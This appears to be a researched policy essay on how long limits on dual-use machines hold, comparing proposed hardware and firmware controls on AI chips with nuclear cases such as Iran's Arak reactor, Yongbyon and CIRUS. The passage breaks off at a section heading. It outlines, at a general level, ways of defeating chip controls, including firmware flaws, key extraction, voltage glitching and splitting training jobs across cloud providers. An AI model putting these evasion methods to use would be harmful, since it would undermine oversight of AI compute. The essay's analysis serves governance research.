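# Hardware, Software and Contractual Limits on Advanced Computing: How Long They Last and How They Are Evaded

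## Kinds of limit and how their durability is measured

A limit on a machine lets people own and run it but keeps them from some of its uses. A research reactor can make isotopes for hospitals and also plutonium for weapons. The chips that train a language model for a bank could train one for an army. A government or manufacturer that does not want to ban such a machine can change its design, lock one of its settings, or make the buyer sign a promise about its use. Governments have used such limits in nuclear diplomacy for decades.

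The practice came to computing later. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and researchers have since proposed building such rules into the chips. The idea appeals partly because chips are physical. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and algorithms across the world. A chip, however, is in only one place at a time, and a few companies control the supply, with Nvidia leading in design and the Taiwanese firm TSMC in manufacture.

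How much a limit achieves depends on how long it holds once somebody wants to defeat it. Its durability is the time, money and risk of detection needed to defeat it at a scale that matters.

### Four kinds of limit

A hardware-embedded limit comes from the physical design of a machine, and only altering or replacing the machine removes it. For example, the nozzle of a diesel pump is often too wide for the filler neck of a petrol car. The redesign of Iran's Arak reactor is also a limit of this kind. In computing, the restricting part can be inside the chip or around it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for AI chips, distinguishes integrated from retrofitted hardware, and both from firmware and software.

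A firmware-enforced limit is part of a device's firmware, the low-level code it loads when it starts, which the manufacturer's digital signature usually protects. An electric bicycle sold in the European Union typically has a motor controller whose code cuts the assistance at 25 km/h, although the motor could assist at higher speeds. Nvidia similarly capped the cryptocurrency-mining speed of some gaming chips, and *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a grant announcement, cites that cap as a precedent for rules on AI hardware.

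A software limit is part of an ordinary program or operating system, which the machine's owner can in principle delete or replace. A familiar example is a trial photo editor that stops opening files after thirty days.

A contractual limit is a promise about use, resale or location, and it is enforced only through monitoring and legal penalties. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of customers who have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that also trains AI models) and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. This can cost less than buying data-centre chips, and it can let a company avoid products under export control.

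Few limits are purely hardware, software or contractual. On the iPhone, the operating system refuses applications that Apple has not authorised, and mechanisms on the chip stop the owner from installing a more permissive one. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that many multiplayer games support their anti-cheat software with a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a lock that a firmware update could add to existing AI chips, but only to those that already have certain hardware security features. The proposed US Chip Security Act would add a legal layer by requiring exporters to fit advanced chips with security mechanisms and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.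 According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the mechanisms may include location checks by server and software authentication. The Act was still a bill when Shao (2026) analysed it in a law-journal note.

Combining limits can make the overall restriction stronger or weaker, depending on how they connect. An attacker can bypass a firmware lock that relies on a key stored in the hardware by defeating either one. If the lock is also backed by a legal penalty and regular inspections, the attacker has to break it and avoid detection.

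### How a chip enforces a rule

Firmware is code, and the owner of a modern processor could rewrite it if a chain of signature checks did not prevent this.

Secure boot is a procedure that makes a chip load only firmware signed by its manufacturer. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, which is a secret number. Anybody can use the matching public key to check the signature but not to produce one, and changing a single character of the firmware makes the signature invalid. When the chip powers on, it first runs a tiny program that the factory stored permanently in read-only memory. That program loads the firmware only if the signature is valid, and the firmware can then check the next layer of code in the same way.

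Secure boot alone does not stop an owner from returning to older, flawed firmware. Suppose version 6 has a flaw that lets users switch off a limit, and version 7 repairs it. Version 6 still carries a genuine signature, so an owner could reinstall it and use the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by recording the lowest version the chip may accept. One way to record it is in one-time fuses, microscopic elements that a pulse of current changes permanently. After the update, the chip blows a fuse and from then on rejects version 6 despite its valid signature. Fuses can also hold a chip's identity and secret keys.

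Attestation lets a remote party check what a chip is running. The remote party sends the chip a random number. The chip combines it with its identity and a digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs the result with a private key meant to stay on the chip, and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner cannot resend an old report that was accurate at the time. However, an attacker who extracts the key from the chip can forge any report.

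Much of the technology for hardware controls already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, as having keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and attestation. The chip's designers built these features to protect cloud customers who share a machine, not to stop a hostile owner from physically tampering with it. This difference matters a good deal for any plan to reuse the features as government controls.

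Regulators measure AI training runs in total floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on their developers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach that total. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would take under twelve days. A rule can restrict either the total FLOP used or a machine's speed, measured in FLOP per second.

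### Reversal, circumvention and erosion

Limits fail in different ways, and the remedies have little in common.

Reversal is openly undoing a limit, as when a state leaves an agreement or a manufacturer removes a restriction. In October 2023 the White House issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The useful measure of durability against reversal is breakout time, which is how long a party needs, once it decides to drop a limit, to reach the capability the limit denied it. Rebuilding a machine takes longer than signing a revocation, and this delay is most of the protection a hardware-embedded limit offers against a government that has changed its mind.

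Circumvention means getting the forbidden result while the limit is formally still in place, as the buyers who trained AI models on gaming chips did with Nvidia's terms of service. It can involve breaking a lock, but it often means finding a route the lock does not cover, such as splitting a large job among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job.

Erosion is the loss of a limit's effect through technological change, without anyone breaking the limit. The main example in AI is algorithmic progress. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that each year developers can reach a given level of performance with less computation, and with cheaper and more scattered hardware. A restriction on computing power can therefore remain intact while the capability it once prevented becomes achievable with less computation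 than it restricts. Making the limit harder to break does not solve this problem. Somebody has to revise the limit, which is harder when it is built into a chip than when it is written in a regulation.

### The cost of unlocking many machines

Durability has several components, and money is the easiest to write down. Suppose a party wants to unlock N chips. It pays a one-time cost F to find a working attack, which covers research, equipment and failed attempts, and then a cost c to apply the attack to each chip. The total is

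C(N) = F + cN

In an example with invented figures, a firmware attack exploits a flaw that costs $50 million to discover, after which a technician can unlock each chip for $10. A bench attack costs only $1 million to develop, but each chip then needs $20,000 of delicate laboratory work.

| Chips unlocked | Firmware attack (F = $50 million, c = $10) | Bench attack (F = $1 million, c = $20,000) |
|---|---|---|
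| 1 | $50.00 million | $1.02 million |
| 1,000 | $50.01 million | $21 million |
| 10,000 | $50.1 million | $201 million |
| 100,000 | $51 million | $2,001 million |

For a single chip, the bench attack is about fifty times cheaper than the firmware attack. The two cost the same at about 2,450 chips, and at 10,000 chips the bench attack costs four times as much. So a chip that is vulnerable only to a cheap attack that must be repeated on every unit can be better protected than one with a weakness that is expensive to find but needs finding only once.

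Assume each unlocked chip has a fixed value v to the attacker, equal to what the attacker would otherwise pay for the same computing power. An attack is profitable when vN exceeds F + cN. If v is greater than c, this happens once N passes F/(v − c). If v is less than c, it never happens, so c is usually the most important number for large buyers. With an invented v of $15,000, the firmware attack is profitable from 3,336 chips onwards, while the bench attack loses $5,000 on every chip it unlocks.

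The formula omits the fact that only the first discoverer has to pay F. Once someone publishes or sells a firmware flaw, the next attacker may get it for almost nothing. The manufacturer can force attackers to pay F again by repairing the flaw, provided the chips install the repair and rollback protection blocks the old version. The per-unit cost, c, must also include ruined chips. If an attack destroys one chip in three and a chip costs $30,000 (invented figures again), the attacker loses one chip for every two successes, which adds $15,000 to c. This is why some designs wipe their keys or blow fuses when they detect an intrusion.

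### Time, detection, scale and cooperation

An attack takes time, as it takes money, first to discover and then to apply. How long it takes to apply depends on how much work the attacker can do in parallel. If the bench attack takes two days per chip and the attacker has twenty benches, 10,000 chips take 1,000 days, which may be long enough for the chips to become outdated. A firmware attack that spreads over a network could finish in an afternoon. Whether an attack is fast enough depends on how long the other side needs to notice and respond.

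The chance of detection depends partly on the hardware. Tamper-evident hardware shows that somebody has opened it, while tamper-proof hardware is meant to make opening it useless. Tamper evidence is easier to achieve, but someone has to inspect the hardware. If a fraction f of a large stock of chips shows signs of tampering and inspectors examine k chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If 1 per cent of the chips have been altered and 300 are inspected, that chance is about 95 per cent. If one chip in ten thousand has been altered, it drops to about 3 per cent. Spot checks therefore work against mass tampering but hardly at all against tampering with a few chips, which is tolerable where the danger lies in large clusters. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can reach the whole stock, which they can't if some of the chips have been smuggled.

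Whether an attack scales depends largely on c, but also on practical constraints such as the number of skilled technicians or specialised microscopes. It is listed separately because public reports of broken security rarely address it and typically establish only that someone defeated one device.

Limits also differ in whether they need the restricted party's continuing cooperation. A contractual limit does, and so does an inspection agreement, since the host can refuse to admit inspectors. A physical redesign needs no cooperation until somebody starts rebuilding. With a usage licence, a signed digital message that lets a particular chip do a fixed amount of work, the chip's owner depends on the party that imposed the limit. The owner has to keep obtaining new licences, and if relations break down, the chip stops working. Because this favours the party that imposed the limit, a buyer may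 refuse to accept it.

### Who is trying to defeat the limit

None of these quantities means much without an opponent in mind. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states.

Commercial actors who want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties mostly look for logical weaknesses: poorly protected firmware, errors in the code that checks licences, or ways to disguise a job as something else. Ansari judges that existing techniques, properly applied, can in principle counter these attempts. Contractual limits also have some force against a company, because its staff might disclose the evasion and a court can seize its assets.

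Non-state groups with money and a permissive host country can also mount physical attacks. They can use commercially available tools to infer a chip's secret keys from its power use, or to disturb its voltage as it checks a licence. Ansari expects such attacks to be carried out selectively rather than on an industrial scale.

States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit individual circuits. Ansari argues that such work does not scale, because doing it to thousands of chips is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". This is plausible for circuit editing, but Ansari gives no cost figure, and a state that values each unlocked chip far above its market price will tolerate a high c in the formula above. Ansari worries more that a state could insert a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture, which would spread the flaw through an entire production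 run. This concern seems better founded. For such a backdoor, F is enormous and c is close to zero.

Ansari concludes from this that a limit need not be unbreakable. It should make circumvention more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and it should leave evidence when a state attacks its own chips, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspections aim to expose diversion of nuclear material. This standard suits a state that has signed a treaty and wants to look compliant, but it does much less against a state that has made no promise or no longer minds getting caught. CNAS instead classifies settings as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, and considers tamper evidence potentially sufficient where occasional physical inspection is possible.

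### What hardware adds to software

There is some reason to be cautious about the common assumption that a limit in hardware is simply stronger. *A Survey of Hardware Improvements to Secure Program Execution*, by Zhao, Shuang and colleagues, describes this as a "common perception" that long lacked a comprehensive study behind it. Intel's SGX, which walls off a protected area inside a processor, has suffered a series of published attacks, and Ansari treats them as a warning about how hard such protection is to get right. Hardware is also hard to repair, since replacing an obsolete cipher built into silicon requires a new chip.

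Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, made a narrower case for hardware in a 2024 essay on his website. He argued that hardware mechanisms add only two things to software ones: resistance to tampering and enforcement from the moment of purchase. Software can already count operations, report a configuration or refuse a job. His argument is a useful check on proposals that present a chip as a new source of knowledge about AI development.

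Resistance to tampering depends on F and c, so it is a matter of degree. Enforcing a limit from the time of purchase also prevents an easier form of evasion, which is never installing the limit. Owners with something to hide will not install a monitoring program that buyers must add themselves, but a mechanism that ships inside every chip reaches them too. Firmware can have the same advantage if the factory loads it and secure boot protects it. Owners of chips already sold, however, can decline a restrictive update if they see it coming. For future chips, CNAS proposes a security module that blocks the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date, but that module would have to be in the hardware before the sale.

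## Reactor redesign and other nuclear limits

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran promised to rebuild an unfinished research reactor near the city of Arak so that it would make little plutonium. It left its uranium-enriching centrifuges mostly as they were, but accepted caps on how many it ran and what they produced. The United States withdrew in May 2018. Within three years Iran had broken all the main caps on enrichment, but it never returned the Arak reactor to its old design. This is about the closest historical case to a side-by-side test of physical and operational limits, though the reactor and the centrifuges differed in other ways that complicate the comparison.

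### How a heavy-water reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element with different atomic weights. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, whose nuclei split easily and keep a chain reaction going. The rest is uranium-238. Each splitting nucleus releases two or three neutrons, and one of them has to split another uranium-235 nucleus for the reaction to continue. Uranium-238 can absorb the spare neutrons and become uranium-239, which decays within days into plutonium-239, a material for bombs.

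Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones do, so most reactors contain a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons. Ordinary water does this well but absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a reaction. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, absorbs far fewer, so a heavy-water reactor can run on unenriched uranium. Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues explain in *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor* that natural uranium fuel holds 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and that virtually all the spare neutrons go into making plutonium. India, Israel and Pakistan have made weapons plutonium in reactors of this basic type.

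The quality of the plutonium depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. Over time, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs a second neutron and turns into plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to design. The United States calls plutonium weapon-grade if it contains less than 7 per cent plutonium-240. An operator who unloads the fuel early gets weapon-grade material, but Ahmad and colleagues calculate that fuel left in the Arak reactor for three and a half years would have contained plutonium with 21 per cent plutonium-240. They cite a US Department of Energy assessment that even this plutonium could give a simple first-generation bomb a yield of one or a few kilotons.

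The amount of plutonium a reactor makes depends mainly on its power. A reactor running on natural uranium makes a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. The original Arak design had a thermal power of 40 megawatts, so 300 days a year at full power would have produced 12,000 megawatt-days of heat and about 11 kilograms of plutonium. Hickey (2021) also gives 11 kilograms, while *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, 2014) puts the maximum at about nine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that a first weapon requires 8 kilograms. On either estimate, Arak could have made enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year.

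Plutonium in spent fuel can't be used in a weapon until the fuel is reprocessed, which means dissolving the intensely radioactive fuel in a shielded plant and chemically separating the plutonium. Hickey found no public evidence that Iran had such a plant. Ahmad and colleagues thought that a state could in theory build a small, crude one in secret. The IAEA assumes that separating enough plutonium for one weapon would take one to three months.

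### What the agreement changed at Arak

The redesign lowered plutonium production through two changes whose effects multiply. Iran would fuel the reactor with uranium enriched to at most 3.67 per cent uranium-235 instead of natural uranium, and would run it at no more than 20 megawatts.

At 3.67 per cent enrichment, each atom of uranium-235 comes with about 26 atoms of uranium-238, down from 140. The reactor needs about the same amount of uranium-235 for a given power, so plutonium production falls almost in proportion to the uranium-238, by a factor of a little over five. Halving the power also halves plutonium production. Together, the two changes reduce output by a factor of about 10.7, from 11 kilograms a year to roughly 1 kilogram, close to the 1.2 kilograms that Hickey reports for the new design. *Annex I*, the nuclear section of the agreement, published by the European Union's diplomatic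 service (EEAS), contains a conceptual design with about 850 grams of plutonium-239 in the core after a 250-day cycle. The plutonium would be about 78 per cent pure, well short of weapon grade. At 1.2 kilograms a year, Iran would have needed almost seven years to make 8 kilograms.

The change only slightly reduced the research Iran could do. With enriched fuel, uranium-238 absorbs fewer neutrons, which leaves more for making medical isotopes. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that a small core with fuel enriched to 5 per cent could supply as many useful neutrons at 10 megawatts as the large natural-uranium core could at 40.

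An operator can reverse a change of fuel or a lower power setting, so these alone would not have been a hardware-embedded limit. Ahmad and colleagues had proposed leaving the reactor vessel in place and filling only its middle with enriched fuel. To return to bomb production, Iran would have had to make about 2,700 natural-uranium fuel rods, run the reactor at 40 megawatts for nine months and then separate the plutonium. Ahmad and colleagues estimated a breakout time of a year or more and expected inspectors to notice quickly.

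Albright and colleagues accepted that the steps would take time but objected that Iran could take most of them openly. It might claim that the converted reactor was unsafe, switch back to natural uranium with inspectors present, and run the reactor for as long as it liked. It would then only have to separate the plutonium, which a secret plant could do in a few months. A foreign government would also hesitate to bomb a reactor full of radioactive fuel. The disagreement is about when to start counting the time available to respond. A year is plenty if other governments react as soon as the fuel changes, but most of it will have passed if they hesitate until Iran openly breaks its promises. Albright and colleagues therefore wanted the conversion to take years to reverse.

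The agreement largely adopted their view by requiring the removal of the calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel channels and the heavy water around them. The old calandria had about 175 channels for fuel and control rods. The new core would have about 78 fuel assemblies, and its diameter would shrink from 3.4 to 2.4 metres and its height from 3.4 to 1.1 metres. Under the EEAS text, Iran had to take out the old calandria, fill its openings with concrete so that the IAEA could verify that it was unusable, and keep it in the country. *Arak Nuclear Complex*, a site history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records that the IAEA confirmed this in January 2016.

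The redesign came with several promises. Iran would make no natural-uranium fuel for the old design. For the lifetime of the reactor, it would ship all spent fuel abroad within a year of unloading or as soon as the material was safe to move. It would not reprocess spent fuel for 15 years. An international partnership would make the first load of fuel outside Iran, and IAEA staff would monitor construction and operation. Hickey regards the removal of spent fuel as the critical provision, because a reactor of almost any design eventually accumulates enough plutonium for a bomb. On that view, the redesign slowed the accumulation, and the contractual requirement to ship spent fuel abroad kept enough plutonium for a bomb from building up in Iran.

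### The caps on enrichment

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so that the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 can be drawn off. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect them in cascades. The same type of machine can make reactor fuel enriched to 3.67 per cent or bomb material enriched to about 90 per cent. An enrichment cap therefore restricts how operators use their machines but leaves the machines capable of enriching further.

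The negotiators chose the caps to lengthen the breakout time, which for enrichment meant the time needed to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, about 25 kilograms. The Obama administration estimated it at two to three months before the agreement and about a year under it. Breakout time depends on both the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile. Albright and colleagues calculated that Iran would need about 1,000 kilograms of hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 per cent for this. With a smaller stockpile, the same centrifuges would take longer, because Iran would have to start partly from natural uranium and use many of them for that first stage.

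A stockpile cap has a weakness: a working plant keeps adding to the stockpile, so the operator has to dilute or export the surplus indefinitely. Albright and colleagues criticised a different proposal, which would have allowed Iran more centrifuges but almost no stockpile, for depending on "something it may simply choose to stop doing one day". The same criticism applies to the 300-kilogram cap that Iran eventually accepted. Iran also needed US cooperation to export surplus enriched uranium, and in May 2019 the United States ended the sanctions waivers that had let foreign partners take it.

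That month Iran's Supreme National Security Council gave the remaining parties 60 days to deliver relief on oil sales and banking, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019). Otherwise Iran would drop the limit on enrichment levels and resume building at Arak. Iran began enriching above 3.67 per cent almost as soon as the 60 days ended. The table lists when it first exceeded each cap after the American withdrawal.

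| Limit | What the agreement allowed | Meant to last until | First exceeded after May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium stockpile | 300 kg of hexafluoride at up to 3.67% | January 2031 | 1 July 2019 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | January 2031 | 7–8 July 2019 |
| Fordow, a plant under a mountain | No uranium enrichment | January 2031 | November 2019 |
| Heavy-water stock | About 130 tonnes | January 2031 | November 2019 |
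| Centrifuges enriching at Natanz, the main plant | 5,060 of the oldest type, IR-1 | January 2026 | November 2020 |
| Arak reactor | No construction on the original design | No end date | No known return to the original design |

In January 2020 Iran announced that it no longer accepted any cap on the number of its centrifuges, but it did not start an additional cascade of faster machines in the main hall at Natanz until ten months later. It enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. By June 2025 it had far more machines than the agreement permitted. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that Israeli and American attacks knocked out nearly 22,000. The agreement had allowed 5,060 for enrichment at Natanz and up to 1,044 at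 Fordow for purposes other than enriching uranium.

Some of the limits on enrichment were physical too. Iran took surplus centrifuges and pipework out of the halls, and it made one research cascade at Natanz inoperable by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. But most of the surplus equipment went into storage in another hall at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. Under the EEAS text, Iran could draw on the store for spare parts. Dismantling a machine and keeping its parts nearby delays its use only by the time needed to reassemble it, and Iran also knew how to build better ones.

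### Why the old reactor did not return

In its ultimatum of May 2019, Iran threatened to take one step at the Arak reactor and another with its centrifuges, over the same grievance and with the same deadline. It carried out only the centrifuge step, which required just a change in how existing machines ran.

In December 2020, the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering the nuclear authorities to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and to restore the old Arak design. Enrichment to 20 per cent began within about five weeks. Eight months later, Hickey wrote that Iran had done no work to rebuild the reactor to its original design. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that a reactor like the original "has to start from scratch in another location". If he was right, the redesign meant that going back would take several years of construction rather than a change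 of fuel.

However, Kamalvandi also gave another explanation, saying that Iran's experts considered the redesigned reactor more efficient for research and wanted to complete it. A limit that improves a machine for its legitimate use gives the owner a reason to keep it. Hickey rightly treats this as a strength of the redesign, but it also means that the fact that Iran did not bring back the old design does not show how hard it would have been to do so.

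Iran's priorities had at least as much influence. Enrichment suited a government that wanted to put pressure on its opponents while leaving room for a deal. Iran could raise the enrichment level from 3.67 to 4.5 per cent, wait for a reaction and raise it again. Hickey observes that plutonium did not offer this flexibility. A plutonium programme would have needed the reactor, natural-uranium fuel and a reprocessing plant before it yielded anything. Iran had little reason to spend years on that when it already had a working enrichment industry and the time it would need to make a bomb that way was falling.

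Another difference is that thousands of centrifuges were running in 2015, while the Arak reactor had never operated. Albright and colleagues estimated that the reactor was almost 90 per cent complete. Iran could resume enrichment at higher levels because it had done so before, but it had no earlier operation to resume at Arak.

Reconstruction went slowly. The agreement gave Iran the leading role, but it relied on foreign partners for design reviews, equipment and the first fuel. A Chinese state company did not sign a design consultation contract until April 2017. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the agreement, reports in *Biden Administration Should Ascertain the Status of Iran’s Arak Reactor* (2021) that firms in Britain, the Czech Republic and Germany also had contracts and that construction lagged. In May 2020 the United States ended the waiver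 that had protected foreign firms working at the site from sanctions. Throughout this period, Iran could make no plutonium at Arak because it had no working reactor of either design there, and an ordinary construction delay would have had the same effect even without the concrete.

The physical change was less complete than the photographs of concrete suggested. According to FDD, Iran modified only the primary cooling circuit, which carries heat away from the core. It put the secondary circuit into service in December 2019, possibly without irreversible changes. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards and a co-author of the 2014 analysis by Albright and colleagues, said both circuits needed modification. Cooling equipment sized for 40 megawatts leaves open the option to run a reactor at that power. The agreement made this problem more likely by calling for Iran to reuse as much of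 the existing plant as possible.

The evidence indicates that removing the calandria made a return to the old design more conspicuous and slower, probably by a year or more. It doesn't show that the concrete held Iran back for a decade, since Iran never visibly tried to undo the change. There is stronger evidence that the operational caps posed almost no physical obstacle when a government wanted to exceed them.

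### Spare tubes and a reactor without partners

The most awkward evidence came in January 2019 from Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who had overseen the concrete work. He said on television that Iran had secretly bought a second set of the tubes that go inside the calandria. According to the translated excerpts in MEMRI's *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2019), he said that only Iran's supreme leader had known. When the negotiators asked Iran to fill the existing tubes, he kept quiet about the others because they would have asked Iran to fill those too. Iran Watch's *Nuclear Chief Says Iran Hid Information About Heavy Water Reactor* (2019) reports that he said elsewhere the purchase would let Iran "quickly revert to the previous position".

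Salehi said the tubes were three or four metres long, which fits the old 3.4-metre core but not the new one. But tubes are only part of a calandria, and Iran would still have had to build the vessel, install it and make about ten tonnes of natural-uranium fuel. Salehi also had a domestic reason to exaggerate how quickly Iran could reverse the redesign. Hardliners were accusing him of ruining the reactor by filling its pit with concrete, and he was explaining that the concrete had gone only into the vessel Iran had removed. Kamalvandi later said the old design would need a new site, which suggests a slower reversal, but he was defending his organisation's failure to carry out the 2020 law.

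FDD called the purchase a clear violation of the deal's intent, and complained that the IAEA had reported no follow-up and that the other parties had stayed silent. The agreement's wording was part of the problem, because the EEAS text covered the existing calandria in detail but did not mention spare components. Disabling a part works only until the part is replaced, so negotiators who rely on this method need an inventory of spares and of the workshops that can make more. The same agreement did this for centrifuges by requiring a count of all rotor tubes and 20 years of monitoring of the machines that made them.

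Iran later decided to finish the reactor without its foreign partners. Iran International reported that Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, said Iran would carry out its own redesign and run a cold test, a trial without a chain reaction, before full commissioning. Iran was not returning to the 40-megawatt design. If it had kept to the new core, plutonium production would have stayed low even after the agreement collapsed. The related promises, including foreign approval of the fuel and the export of spent fuel, would have been in much greater doubt. If the spent fuel stayed in the country, a reactor producing 1.2 kilograms of plutonium a year would make enough for a bomb in under seven years.

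### The site since June 2025

Israel bombed the reactor on 19 June 2025, during a twelve-day campaign against Iranian nuclear sites that the United States later joined. According to Dawn, the Israeli military said it had aimed at the structure of the reactor's core seal, and the IAEA found damage to key buildings. Satellite images published by NDTV showed that the upper part of the dome had collapsed. The IAEA (2025) said the reactor, which it calls Khondab, was still under construction and contained no nuclear material, so the attack posed no radiation danger. Albright and colleagues had warned that a government would be reluctant to bomb an operating reactor, but the slow rebuild had kept this one empty, making it a safer target.

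On 27 March 2026 Israel attacked the site again. Shafaq News' *IAEA* (2026) quotes an IAEA statement from two days later that the heavy-water production plant next to the reactor was severely damaged and no longer operational. Iranian media reported that the reactor was also hit, but the IAEA statement did not mention this. Israel justified the strike by saying that Iran was trying to rebuild the plant. Kurdistan24's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says Iranian Heavy Water Plant Damaged After Israeli Strike* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Iran had neither completed the reactor nor converted it as the 2015 agreement required.

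Inspections have broken down since the 2025 attacks. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally unworkable, according to the agency's report to its member states (IAEA, 2026). In June the agency said it could not provide any information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to The Pioneer's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*. Reuters reported in Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that, as of 13 November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began.

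After inspectors leave, outsiders can still monitor a limit that depends on a large building, such as a reactor, at least from above. The IAEA assessed the heavy-water plant without Iran's permission, using satellite images and its knowledge of the site. A cap on material is harder to monitor because uranium hexafluoride travels in cylinders that fit on a lorry, and outsiders soon lose track of it.

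### Yongbyon

North Korea shut down, disabled and restarted a plutonium reactor, so its record is a better guide to how long reversal takes. The five-megawatt (electric) reactor at Yongbyon burns natural uranium and uses graphite as its moderator. Graphite, like heavy water, absorbs few neutrons, so the reactor makes plutonium efficiently, at about 6 kilograms a year.

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze the reactor, and IAEA inspectors applied seals and installed cameras, but nobody altered the reactor itself. In December 2002, as the agreement collapsed, North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. The reactor was running again by late February 2003, a little over two months after the announcement.

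In a later round of talks, American officials sought stronger measures that would take about a year to undo. North Korea shut the reactor down in July 2007, and American technicians began supervising work to disable it that November. North Korean workers began moving the fuel rods into a storage pond, cut the secondary cooling pipes and stripped the inside of the cooling tower. In June 2008 they blew up the tower in front of invited television crews. The talks then failed over verification, and in April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again. That November it announced that it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 spent fuel rods.

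The reactor stayed idle until 2013. North Korea announced that April that it would restart the reactor, and by the end of August satellite images showed steam coming from the turbine building. The engineers had not rebuilt the cooling tower, whose demolition was the most photographed part of the disabling. They brought in river water through a new pumping system instead, which was cheaper.

When the reactor was only sealed, restarting it took a little over two months from the announcement. After the disabling it took roughly five, although preparations may have begun before the announcement in either case. Physical disabling therefore added some delay, but far less than the six years the reactor stood idle. For most of that time North Korea simply did not restart it, and meanwhile it built a uranium enrichment plant on the same site, which it showed to American visitors in 2010. Crediting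 the disabling with all six years would overstate its effect more than tenfold. For the same reason, Arak's ten years without plutonium should not automatically be credited to its redesign.

North Korea has operated the reactor intermittently since then. In June 2025 the head of the IAEA said the reactor was probably in its seventh operating cycle and North Korea had probably resumed reprocessing the reactor's fuel (UN News, 2025). The agency has to judge this from a distance because it has no access to the country.

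### CIRUS

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India's first large reactor, a 40-megawatt heavy-water research reactor named CIRUS, and the United States sold India heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the promise came with no change to the reactor itself. The agreement did not provide for international inspections, and the IAEA did not yet exist.

The reactor's design did not help enforce the promise. CIRUS was based on Canada's NRX reactor, which Ahmad and colleagues note was originally designed to provide plutonium for the American bomb programme in the Second World War. It ran on natural uranium, so India could make its own fuel without an enrichment plant, and the suppliers could not use fuel as leverage. In the 1960s India built a reprocessing plant nearby and separated plutonium from the spent fuel.

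On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", with possible uses in mining and excavation, and argued that this was within the terms of its promise. Canada had rejected that reading in advance. In 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wrote to Indira Gandhi that Canada would suspend cooperation if India tested. India circumvented the limit through the wording of the contract, without any technical workaround, because "peaceful purposes" had no agreed definition that excluded an explosive.

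The penalties came after the event and did not take the capability away. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their conditions of sale. CIRUS kept running until 2010 and, according to Ahmad and colleagues, made enough plutonium for about one bomb a year on average. From 1985 India also had a larger reactor of the same family, Dhruva.

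In 1991 the United States discovered that China was building the Es-Salam reactor in Algeria, and feared it would be a 50-megawatt natural-uranium reactor that could make 10 to 13 kilograms of plutonium a year. China replied that the power would be 15 megawatts and the fuel enriched to 3 per cent, which by American calculations meant slightly less than one kilogram a year. Algeria also accepted IAEA safeguards, and the crisis ended. Ahmad and colleagues used this case as their precedent for Arak. Es-Salam has the same moderator as CIRUS, but its owner depends on enriched fuel from a supplier that can stop delivering it, much as the owner of a licensed chip would depend on new usage licences.

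### Converting research reactors to weaker fuel

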